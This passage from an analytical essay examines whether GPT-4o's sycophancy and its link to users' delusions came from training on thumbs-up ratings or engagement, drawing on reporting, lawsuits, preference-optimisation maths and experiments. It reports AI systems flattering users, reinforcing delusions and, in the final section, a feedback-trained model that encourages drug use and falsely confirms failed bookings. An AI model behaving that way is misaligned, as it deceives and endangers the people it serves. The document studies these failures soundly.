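The Times's account covers both training and launch selection, which are easy to confuse. It reports that OpenAI's training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked, which is an approval signal. Its claims about people coming back daily concern the A/B test used in launch selection. The Times does not report that OpenAI used return visits as a training reward, and its account contains nothing like Chai's reward model. Yet The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises the investigation as showing that OpenAI "optimized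 the chatbot specifically to boost interaction rates", which a reader could easily take to mean a training reward. The Times's own statement that the company "turned a dial" that made usage go up could be read the same way.

Return visits may not have decided the launch, because users also preferred HH's replies and OpenAI might have chosen it for that reason alone. OpenAI would have had to choose between the two measures if users had liked another version less but returned to it more often, but it has not published the results for the versions it rejected.

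Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot, and that some colleagues could not see why it would matter. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure inside the company. OpenAI counts five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness between May 2024 and May 2025, so return visits may have influenced more launches than the one the Times describes.

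### The thumbs-up explanation and the calendar

HH was the default for only about four days, but GPT-4o remained available for most of another year. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested and OpenAI brought it back. The company retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that by then only 0.1 per cent of users chose it every day. If that share applies to the 800 million weekly users the Times mentions, it is about 800,000 people.

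| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
| January to March 2025 | Adele Lopez's first few cases of "awakened" chatbots |
| March 2025 | OpenAI's leaders receive a wave of strange emails from users |
| 27 March 2025 | OpenAI releases the update that staff call GG |
| Start of April 2025 | Lopez's cases surge |
| 10 April 2025 | OpenAI lets ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations |
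| 24–25 April 2025 | OpenAI releases HH |
| 27 April 2025 | OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| 28 April 2025 | OpenAI begins the rollback, which takes about a day |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, which returns after protests |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

HH cannot have started the surge, because the surge began about three weeks before HH was released. The emails also support the early date, independently of Lopez's reading of Reddit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders heard from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called it behaviour "we hadn't seen before".

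Two lawsuits put the change at roughly the same time. According to *J. Irwin AMENDED OpenAI Complaint* (2025), Jacob Irwin sent ChatGPT 10 to 20 messages a day for work through the end of March 2025, even after a difficult break-up in December 2024. *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) alleges that Brooks had used ChatGPT for emails and work tasks for nearly two years before the product changed without warning. Both men have a reason to blame the product rather than themselves. But OpenAI should be able to check how many messages Irwin sent, so a false figure would be risky. And if distress alone had been enough to change Irwin's use, it might have changed that winter, after the break-up.

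Cases also continued after the rollback. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The newspaper describes the chatbot as a "yes-man echo chamber" for some people throughout the spring and summer. The version that OpenAI restored may explain this. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company went back to GG, its late March update, to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman had by then posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them.

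*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item published by DeepLearning.AI, differs from the Times in reporting that OpenAI went back to a version from November 2024. If so, cases continued on a model that predated the surge, and memory, shared prompts or the users' existing conversations would become more likely causes. The Times is more likely to be right, since it spoke to employees and OpenAI wrote that it had restored "the previous GPT‑4o version". A November model would not fit that description if GG came out in March.

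The latest alleged harm dates from GPT-4o's last weeks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a suit by the parents of Bowen Wan, who died on 12 February 2026. They allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her seizure medication, urged her to hide it from her doctors and praised her for refusing a blood test. OpenAI had not answered in court, and the claims are unproven. If they are true, GPT-4o could still encourage a dangerous decision more than nine months after the rollback. But by 2026 most people were using newer models, and those who stayed with GPT-4o may have differed from other users in ways that also affected their risk.

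The narrow version of the thumbs-up explanation, that the reward added in April caused the wave of cases, does not fit the dates. A broader version, that some approval signal had already shaped GG or an earlier update, fits them well, but so do other explanations. GG might have been trained on new example replies or given a more intimate character, or users might have found it clever enough to take seriously.

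GG may not have started the surge either. OpenAI released it on 27 March, and the Times does not say when in March the emails arrived. If many came before the release, an earlier change must have contributed. ChatGPT was also growing, from 500 million weekly users at the time of the first post-mortem to 800 million by November. More users would mean more cases even if the risk to each stayed the same, but this growth does not easily explain a jump within a few weeks. The memory update of 10 April came too late to start the surge, but it could have made individual cases last longer.

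### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI's two posts leave it unclear whether thumbs-up ratings influenced the earlier updates. In the first, OpenAI describes "incorporating user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback" as part of how it normally teaches its models to apply its principles. In the second, it writes that the April update "introduced an additional reward signal" based on the same ratings. OpenAI may previously have used ratings less directly, for instance to choose example replies, and made them a reward only in April. Or it may already have had one reward based on user feedback and added another in April. If the first reading is right, the broader thumbs-up explanation is weaker for GG but still possible, since ratings can affect a model through the examples it learns from.

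OpenAI has not explained what its primary reward signal measured, or how heavily it weighted that signal and the ratings. It has said little about the contents of the five major updates, and it admitted in May that its release notes lacked enough information about the changes. "Fresher data" could mean recent web pages, recent conversations with users or new example replies, and each would support a different explanation. OpenAI also has not published sycophancy scores for the versions before HH. Scores from May 2024 onwards would show whether the flattery rose gradually or jumped with GG.

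Outsiders can also no longer measure some of this themselves. OpenAI has removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app, and Ground News' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* carried a notice that developers would lose access on 16 February 2026 to chatgpt-4o-latest, one of the versions OpenAI offered them. OpenAI could still run the same prompts on every old version it has kept.

### What OpenAI says it wants

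In its August 2025 post on what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI said it doesn't measure success by time spent but still cares whether people return. Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman, likewise told the Times that a person who returns has found ChatGPT "useful enough to come back to". The company calls its aim "healthy engagement".

This is reasonable for most people, who also return to a good dictionary. But the number of daily users doesn't measure whether their use is healthy. Someone who asks for one recipe a day and someone who talks to a chatbot until four every morning each count as one daily user. OpenAI had reason to worry about the second person. Its research with MIT, which included a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people, had linked heavy use to worse outcomes.

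In its first post-mortem, OpenAI promised to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but did not say how it would measure that. It could ask people months later whether the chatbot had been good for them, which would give it a better approval signal. But if it counted the people still using ChatGPT, it would be measuring engagement, and someone who had become dependent would count as very satisfied.

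The clearest evidence of an engagement target comes from October 2025. According to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He wrote that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users 5 per cent by the end of the year. A company can pursue such a goal through advertising, new features or lower prices as well as the model's personality, and the Times does not report that the goal became a training reward. Still, Turley's complaint about the safer model suggests that he saw its personality as part of the problem, which would give staff a motive to make it warmer. That same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and customers could soon choose a friendlier personality.

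### Why fixing the behaviour does not explain it

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusional thinking. OpenAI said that a further update in October helped the model recognise distress and calm conversations. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could not pick up harmful patterns across long conversations. The MIT laboratory that had studied ChatGPT with OpenAI also found a significant improvement in simulated crises, but GPT-5 still responded poorly when users described feeling addicted to a chatbot.

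After GPT-5's release, OpenAI also estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another estimate was that 0.15 per cent, or about 1.2 million, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. We cannot tell from these figures whether the new model reduced the problem without a count made in the same way for GPT-4o in the spring.

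Developers can use post-training to suppress a behaviour whatever its source, so the reduction after new post-training doesn't prove that the old post-training caused the behaviour. For example, a base model can continue a racist rant because its pretraining text contained such rants, and post-training can then make the finished chatbot refuse to write one.

When a round of training fixes a problem, that does not show that an earlier round caused it. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's first repair, which did not involve retraining the model. On the night of 27 April its engineers changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's first message, and the company says this quickly reduced much of the harm. Few people would infer that the previous prompt had caused HH's flattery, since OpenAI's explanation concerns the model's training.

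The rollback is better evidence because it reversed a particular change. When OpenAI replaced HH with its predecessor, the extreme flattery stopped, so something in the update had made the flattery worse. The cause could have been the new reward, the memory work, the fresher data or any other changes in the update. GPT-5 is even weaker evidence, since a new model can differ from GPT-4o in its pretraining text, examples and rewards all at once.

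### What the lawsuits have produced

Lawsuits could make the missing records public, because American courts can require a company to hand over internal documents and let its staff be questioned under oath. By October 2026, OpenAI faced around 80 suits from individuals and states over harm to users and the public, according to an unofficial count in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026). Many of the complaints allege that the company designed ChatGPT to keep people talking, but a complaint is one side's account, written before a court has tested any evidence.

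In *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, lawyers for a man who nearly died allege that OpenAI built GPT-4o "to maximize engagement" and to seem an irreplaceable confidant. They quote OpenAI's admission, in its first post-mortem, that GPT-4o had become overly supportive. The post-mortem blames short-term feedback and gives thumbs-up ratings as its example of a user signal. This is good evidence that OpenAI released a sycophantic model, but poor evidence that it trained one to prolong conversations. The family of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who took his own life in April 2025, makes a similar claim. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT drew him away from the people around him "in the pursuit of deeper engagement". Their lawyers can show what ChatGPT wrote to him, but they can't tell from his messages which reward, if any, taught it to write that way.

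Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 in *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026). According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the complaint quotes an email to OpenAI's board from Jan Leike, who led a team working on the control of future AI systems. Leike wrote that the company put product and revenue first and safety third. Florida also alleges that OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safety for one week in 2024 instead of several months. Unlike most of what the plaintiffs cite, the email is an internal record, and it supports the charge that commercial aims came first. But the quoted passage is about the company's priorities, not how it scored replies. A rushed test in 2024 also cannot by itself explain why cases surged almost a year later.

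On 12 June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for records. A source told Reuters that it covered user engagement and retention, among many other subjects (*OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*, 2026). Tom's Hardware described it as an information-gathering step rather than a formal accusation. The request for engagement records shows what the states suspect, but it is not evidence of what the records contain.

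Then, on 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the complaints allege OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in ways that encourage trust, and that ChatGPT can therefore reinforce dangerous beliefs. The article notes that the allegations had not yet been proven in court.

Judges have so far dealt mainly with procedure. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge brought together several California cases, including Brooks's (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases and reported that one purpose was to handle the exchange of evidence jointly. In April a federal judge allowed the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself to continue its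 suit, because he doubted that a related state case would resolve it (Law360, *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*, 2025). Neither judge made a finding about how OpenAI trained GPT-4o.

Some internal OpenAI records became public in September 2026 in a different dispute. Katz (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*, reports that they show OpenAI and Microsoft employees warning privately that AI products could replace journalism. The Code Orange memo, which employees rather than a court made public, therefore remains the most direct evidence of an engagement target. A list of the rewards behind GG and their weights would be the most useful document for determining cause.

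The courts may never need that list. The Californian plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous (*California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, National Law Review, 2026), and a jury could agree without deciding which stage of training made it dangerous. The eight states rely partly on consumer law. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes their charge as marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at risk. To win on the marketing claim, a state would have to prove that OpenAI's public statements were misleading, which it could do even if the flattery came entirely from the pretraining text.

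## Whether users reward the behaviour, and what follows if they do

The approval explanation assumes that people who compare a flattering reply with a candid one tend to prefer the flattering one. Researchers can test this without OpenAI's records. If people don't prefer flattery, a reward based on thumbs-up ratings should have made ChatGPT less sycophantic. The explanation also requires that the preference be strong enough to change a model's behaviour, and that agreement alone can leave a person deluded.

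### What raters preferred

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used 15,000 pairs of replies from a large collection Anthropic already had, in which people had chosen the reply they preferred from each pair. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and how well a reply matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of being preferred when the others stay the same. The regression correctly predicted people's choices for 71.3 per cent of pairs that were not used to fit it, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data.

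Of the 23 features tested, matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chances of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies. A model trained on these ratings could be both agreeable and truthful until a user said something false, when it would have to give up one or the other. The result is also a correlation, and replies that agreed with the user may have been better in some way that none of the features captured.

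To test agreement against truth, Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 misconceptions and, for each, compared a persuasive reply that endorsed it with a reply that corrected it and explained why. The reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot at the time, usually scored the correction higher. But it scored the false reply higher 45 per cent of the time for the hardest misconceptions, and in 95 per cent of all cases when the correction came without an explanation. Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Each false reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so a chatbot's everyday flattery would probably have been preferred less often.

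The raters did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so the false replies fooled them without appealing to their own beliefs. A user who already believes the misconception has another reason to like a reply that endorses it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that training therefore produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. Paid raters often judge replies to somebody else's prompt, whereas a thumbs-up nearly always comes from the person who asked. Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, but if it is right, OpenAI's reward based on user ratings was riskier than ordinary preference data.

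Even when a reward model favours some flattering replies, training on it need not make a chatbot more sycophantic overall. Sharma and colleagues tested the Claude 2 reward model with best-of-N sampling, in which it picked the highest-scoring of N replies, as Chai's did. As N rose to 32, the chatbot became less likely to change its answers to suit the user or to repeat the user's mistakes, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. When they used the same reward model for reinforcement learning, the chatbot instead repeated users' mistakes more often as training went on, and its feedback on a piece of writing depended more on whether the user claimed to like it. Some sycophancy was already present before the reinforcement learning began.

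### Advice that takes the user's side

People who ask for advice about a quarrel have more at stake than a rater who reads about a stranger's misconception, and chatbots often take their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

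To find out how people respond to this, the researchers asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants were randomly assigned a version of GPT-4o that approved of what they had done or one that disapproved. Those with the approving chatbot rated the quality of its replies 9 per cent higher and their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13 per cent higher. They also had more trust in its competence and honesty. They were 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right, and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

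In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's dilemma and read a single prepared reply. Their judgements moved further, with increases of 62 and 43 per cent in how right they felt. People may be easier to sway about a quarrel they have only read about, because they know nothing else about it. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an approving one.

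These experiments compare approval with condemnation. In the live chats, one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, according to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). A good friend would often do neither, and might instead say that both people sounded tired and ask what the other one would say about it. Participants could not choose such a reply, so the results do not show that people prefer flattery to tactful candour. Cheng and colleagues say they had no neutral version because people often took neutral replies for approval. The disapproving chatbot still scored about 5 out of 7 for quality, which suggests that people can value criticism even when it is blunt and one-sided.

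"Dependence" in the title also means something weaker than emotional dependence. It refers to what people said they would do after one conversation, and the study did not track whether they came back or found it hard to stay away.

People did not recognise the flattery. They described the approving chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one. This is the more troubling finding for the approval explanation, because developers cannot rely on users to mark down sycophantic replies that may seem impartial to them.

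### Liking a chatbot and benefiting from it

A single conversation is also little guide to what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot every day. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a longer trial. Its researchers made five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They did this by adding a pattern, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity or subtracting it. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the versions differed in even steps and that the warmer ones were just as coherent as the colder ones. The researchers then randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

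As the title states, the effects depended on both the dose of warmth and the length of exposure. This matters for training because a thumbs-up or a choice between two replies records a reaction at one moment. If warmth affects people differently after a month, a reward based on such reactions will miss the change, however many of them a company collects. Testing five doses can also show whether people want as much warmth as possible or prefer a moderate amount, which a comparison of two chatbots cannot show.

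Research by OpenAI and MIT on heavy ChatGPT use shows why liking a chatbot is a poor measure of benefiting from it. According to Dohnány and colleagues' summary, heavy use was associated with more loneliness, social isolation and emotional dependence, mainly because of a subset of the most isolated participants. The heaviest users were also more likely to regard ChatGPT as a friend. They may have been lonely before they used it heavily, but even then their fondness for it did not mean that it was helping them.

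The experiments on flattery also don't show that users would approve of a chatbot that tries to keep them from leaving. A user may give a thumbs-down to a chatbot that complains at every goodbye and still stay for another ten minutes. Some of the people Vecchione's team interviewed disliked the questions that kept their chats going.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong tendency

Training can turn a preference for flattery of only a few percentage points into a chatbot that flatters people constantly, as some simple mathematics shows.

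In the usual form of preference optimisation, a model earns a reward for each reply and pays a penalty for moving away from the model that training started with. For a given prompt, let q be the probability that the starting model gives a certain reply, p the probability that the new model gives it, and r the reward for it. The number β sets the size of the penalty. Training looks for the probabilities p that maximise

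average of r − β × average of log(p / q)

where both averages are over the new model's replies. The second average, known as the KL divergence, is zero if the model has not changed and grows as it moves away. Making a reply slightly more likely changes the total in proportion to r − β log(p / q) − β. At the maximum this quantity must be the same for every reply, because otherwise the model could gain by moving probability from one reply to another. It follows that log(p / q) equals r / β plus a constant, and therefore

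p = q × exp(r / β) / Z

where exp is the exponential function and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small β means a small penalty, and so strong optimisation. DPO aims for the same result.

Now suppose that a model can give only two kinds of reply, clinging and ordinary, and that all replies of one kind earn the same reward. When we divide one probability by the other, Z cancels out:

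new odds of clinging = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

The reward gap is the reward for a clinging reply minus the reward for an ordinary one. The table applies the formula to two starting models, one that clings in 5 per cent of its replies and one that clings in 0.1 per cent.

| Reward gap / β | Odds multiplied by | Model that starts at 5% | Model that starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
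| 2 | 7.4 | 28% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 55 | 74% | 5% |
| 6 | 403 | 95.5% | 29% |
| 12 | about 163,000 | more than 99.9% | 99.4% |

The starting tendency matters most, relative to the reward, when optimisation is weak, and it then determines whether users notice a problem. At a ratio of 2, one model clings in more than a quarter of its replies and the other in fewer than one in a hundred, although both had the same reward. At 6 the first model clings only about three times as often as the second, and at 12 they cling almost equally often. In percentage points, however, the gap grows until a ratio of about 5 and then shrinks, so the starting tendency can still make a large difference when optimisation is fairly strong.

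The same formula shows how training can turn a slight preference for flattery into a large increase in it. Reward models commonly use a scale on which the gap between two replies equals the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers one to the other. If 56 per cent of people prefer the flattering reply, about the size of the largest effects in Sharma's data, the gap is log(56/44), or 0.24. With an illustrative β of 0.1, the gap divided by β is 2.4, which raises the odds of flattery elevenfold. A model that flattered 5 per cent of the time before training would then do so 37 per cent of the time, more than seven times as often.

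Real training only approximates this. It stops before the optimum, and it learns from replies that the model produces, so a kind of reply that appears once in a billion attempts will probably never be rewarded. If a reply's starting probability is zero, no reward can raise it. A second reward that favours candour can also shrink the gap or reverse it, as OpenAI believes its primary reward did before April 2025.

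The formula also makes it harder to treat pretraining and reward as rival explanations. In the table, the model that ends at 29 per cent would have stayed at 0.1 per cent without the reward, and the reward could not have increased the behaviour if the model had started at zero. The starting model has normally already been through SFT, so its tendencies come from the example replies used in that stage as well as from its pretraining text.

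### When training amplifies agreement

Some flattering replies earn more reward than others, since some are eloquent and some are clumsy. Shapira and colleagues account for this variation. For prompts in which the user holds a false belief, they divide the starting model's replies into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Training makes agreement more common if, and only if, the average of exp(r / β) is higher for the agreeing replies than for the correcting ones. (Their own β multiplies the reward, so it is the inverse of the β used here.) With weak optimisation, the test reduces to whether agreeing replies earn a higher reward on average.

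With stronger optimisation, a few exceptional replies can matter more than the average. In an invented example, every correcting reply gets a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing replies get 0, but the tenth is so well written that it gets 3, so agreeing replies average 0.3. Training with β at 2 reduces the odds of agreement by about 18 per cent. Lowering β to 0.5 strengthens the optimisation, and training then multiplies the odds by more than five because the model writes the exceptional reply far more often. A developer who checked only the average rewards would expect training to make the model less sycophantic.

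Shapira and colleagues trace the average gap back to the raters. It depends on how strongly raters prefer agreement in each comparison between an agreeing and a correcting reply, measured in log-odds, rather than on how often they prefer it. Suppose that in nine comparisons out of ten, 60 per cent of raters favour agreement, while in the tenth the agreeing reply is so bad that 99 per cent favour the correction. Agreement wins most of the comparisons, but the average of the log-odds is slightly negative because the one strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences. A reward model that fits these choices will therefore favour correction on average.

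The researchers tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took quiz questions and added a user's wrong guess or a challenge to a right answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, and correcting replies scored higher for the rest. This may help to explain Sharma's mixed results, because whether sycophancy rises overall depends on the mixture of prompts and the size of the score gap on each.

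Shapira and colleagues then used best-of-N sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of several replies. Agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. The mathematics nearly guarantees this, but the test does show that gaps measured on replies written to order also predict what happens to replies a model writes on its own. Because the test used quiz questions, it does not show how large the gaps are for praise, romance or spiritual revelation.

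They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common, and prove that it changes the result of training as little as possible. In the example with two kinds of reply, the penalty equals the reward gap, so a model that started at 5 per cent would stay there instead of rising to 28. It would not fall below 5 per cent, because the correction removes only the increase that preference optimisation would have caused.

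Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty, though they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. To apply it, a developer needs software that can detect when a reply agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. Shapira's team warn that neutrality is hard to distinguish from mild endorsement, and Cheng's participants also had trouble telling them apart. A model trained against imperfect software could also learn to flatter in ways the software misses. There may also be no false belief to detect when, for example, someone asks whether he was right to walk out on his brother.

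### From agreement to delusion

A chatbot can agree too often without driving people to delusion. Chandra and colleagues describe an accountant, Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness and began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed that he was "trapped in a false universe", and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. They model a user who reasons by Bayes' rule to try to show how agreement alone could make a rational person nearly certain of something false.

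In the model, even a chatbot that states only facts can do this, by choosing which of its two pieces of evidence to mention. Each piece has a 60 per cent chance of favouring the truth, so an impartial chatbot's reports favour the falsehood 40 per cent of the time. A chatbot that always tries to please the user picks a fact that supports what she has just said, if there is one. If she has voiced the false belief, it can do so unless both facts favour the truth, so 64 per cent of its reports support the falsehood, compared with 16 per cent if she has voiced the true belief.

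Since she voices each belief in proportion to her confidence in it, her confidence affects the evidence she receives. By these figures, once she is more than about 71 per cent sure of the falsehood, the next report is more likely to support it than to count against it. If she starts from even odds, she reaches 77 per cent after hearing three more reports for the false side than for the true one. From then on, each report is more likely than not to make her surer, although everything she hears is true. She goes wrong by assuming that the chatbot chose its facts at random.

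Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up reports at random rather than to please the user. It caused some delusional spirals, but the sycophantic chatbot caused significantly more at every setting. Falsehoods alone therefore do not explain the result, which also depends on how the user's opinions determine what the chatbot says next.

They then told the user exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses what to report, but left her to work out how often it was flattering her. She fared much better, but among chatbots that could invent evidence, those that flattered her in 10 to 50 per cent of rounds still caused more spirals than an impartial one. Heavier flattery was less dangerous because she soon noticed it and stopped trusting the chatbot. A flattering chatbot that kept to the facts caused more spirals in this user than one that made things up, because its bias was harder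 to detect. Torres and Allan Brooks both carried on talking to their chatbots after they came to suspect flattery.

The model's user starts at even odds, which makes her easier to mislead than most people would be about a new law of physics or a false universe. If she had started by giving the falsehood one chance in a thousand, she would need about 17 more reports for it than against it to reach even odds. Until then, she would nearly always voice the true belief, and a chatbot that agreed with everything she said would make her surer of it. Sycophancy of this kind can lead an undecided person to a false belief, but it does not explain how Torres became unsure whether the world was real. For that, the chatbot would have had to introduce the idea that it wasn't, or encourage a passing remark about it far more than it encouraged his doubts about the idea.

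She also has nobody else to ask. If she heard two impartial facts from her sister for each of the chatbot's reports, and gave them the same weight, the evidence would on average pull her back towards the truth. Even if she were certain of the falsehood and the chatbot stated only facts chosen to please her, 52 per cent of what she heard would favour the truth. With only one fact from her sister for each report, the evidence would still pull her slightly towards the falsehood. A chatbot that discourages someone from talking to friends could therefore make its flattery more dangerous without flattering them any more.

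It is uncertain how closely real chatbots resemble the one in the model. Chandra and colleagues cite benchmark tests as a rough sign that current models respond sycophantically 50 to 70 per cent of the time. But a chatbot that gives in when a user disputes a test answer may not be as sycophantic in selecting evidence throughout a conversation about the nature of reality.

In the loop that Dohnány and colleagues describe, the chatbot's own paranoia can also grow as the conversation goes on, which Chandra's model does not include. They simulated conversations between an office worker and a chatbot, and had another copy of GPT-4o-mini rate how paranoid each message was. A one-unit increase in the chatbot's paranoia predicted an increase of 0.37 in the user's next message, and a one-unit increase in the user's paranoia predicted an increase of 0.45 in the chatbot's.

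By themselves, those figures describe a loop that fades. When they are multiplied, a one-unit increase in the user's paranoia comes back to him as about 0.17, and on the next circuit as about 0.03. For paranoia to keep growing, earlier paranoia would also have to persist on each side, or something else would have to keep adding to it. The researchers also instructed the chatbot to play six characters, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions, so the simulation does not show which of these a chatbot would resemble without instructions. The same relationship also applies to decreases, so a calmer reply predicts a calmer user.

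Dohnány and colleagues suspect that users are most at risk when they feel a personal bond with the chatbot, because they then stop doubting what it tells them. Two of the team are clinicians who have seen similar cases among patients with emerging psychosis and mania. Cheng's experiments suggest that perceived authority matters more than affection. A warm, friendly style did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but people who saw the adviser as more objective were swayed more by its flattery. Dohnány's team also cite a study in which people's beliefs shifted more if they saw a chatbot as intelligent, while whether they saw it as conscious mattered less. But reading one friendly reply doesn't create a bond, so Cheng's experiments cannot rule out that affection matters after months of conversation.

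People also differ in how much evidence they need to become certain, and Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychosis tend to need very little. If the user in Chandra's model treated each report as favouring one side by 3 to 1, when the true ratio is 3 to 2, she would be 99 per cent sure of the falsehood once the reports for it led by five instead of 12. She would also reach the truth sooner if the early reports happened to favour it, but if they favoured the falsehood, there would be less time for later evidence to correct her before she became certain.

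## Experiments that train models on user feedback, engagement or warmth

The mathematics of preference optimisation shows how a slight human preference for flattering replies could make flattery common in trained models. It does not show what a model would learn from a particular reward, because the model may find unexpected ways to earn it. Researchers can test this by training a model on the reward and comparing it with the same model before training. Because they control what changes, the results are better evidence of cause than chat logs or a company's history of updates.

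### Training on thumbs-up from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to earn good ratings from simulated users. This small Meta model had already been through safety training, and another copy of it played most of the users. In each round, the users talked to the chatbot and rated its replies. The researchers then trained it to make the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely, and used the new version in the next round. Their method, KTO, works much like DPO but does not need pairs of replies. This suits thumbs-up data, because users rarely rate two answers to the same question.

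The researchers used four settings. In the first, someone tells a therapy chatbot that he wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and rates the chatbot well if it supports him. In the second, a user asks for help with a booking. In the third, someone is undecided about a risky step, such as trying a first cigarette. In the fourth, users ask political questions that reveal their own opinions. Every conversation lasted only one or two turns.

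Before training, the model behaved almost entirely well, apart from some bad advice to undecided users. Within a few rounds it was encouraging people in the therapy setting to take drugs, steal or use violence, and advising them how. It agreed with political views, however extreme. With undecided users, it left out the drawbacks of the harmful choice, which made them much more likely to choose it. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times as large, also became more harmful after the same training.

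The booking setting shows how a chatbot can learn to deceive without anyone rewarding deception itself. A user asks for a flight, and the chatbot tries to book it with a software tool, which returns an error the user cannot see. If the chatbot reports the error, the user is annoyed and tends to give a poor rating. But a model's replies vary at random, and occasionally one confirms the booking anyway. The user cannot check and is pleased, so training makes false confirmations more likely, and the next round contains more of them to reward. The chatbot also learned two other ways to avoid admitting the error. It asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong, or it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether he really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

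### When only 2 per cent of users are vulnerable

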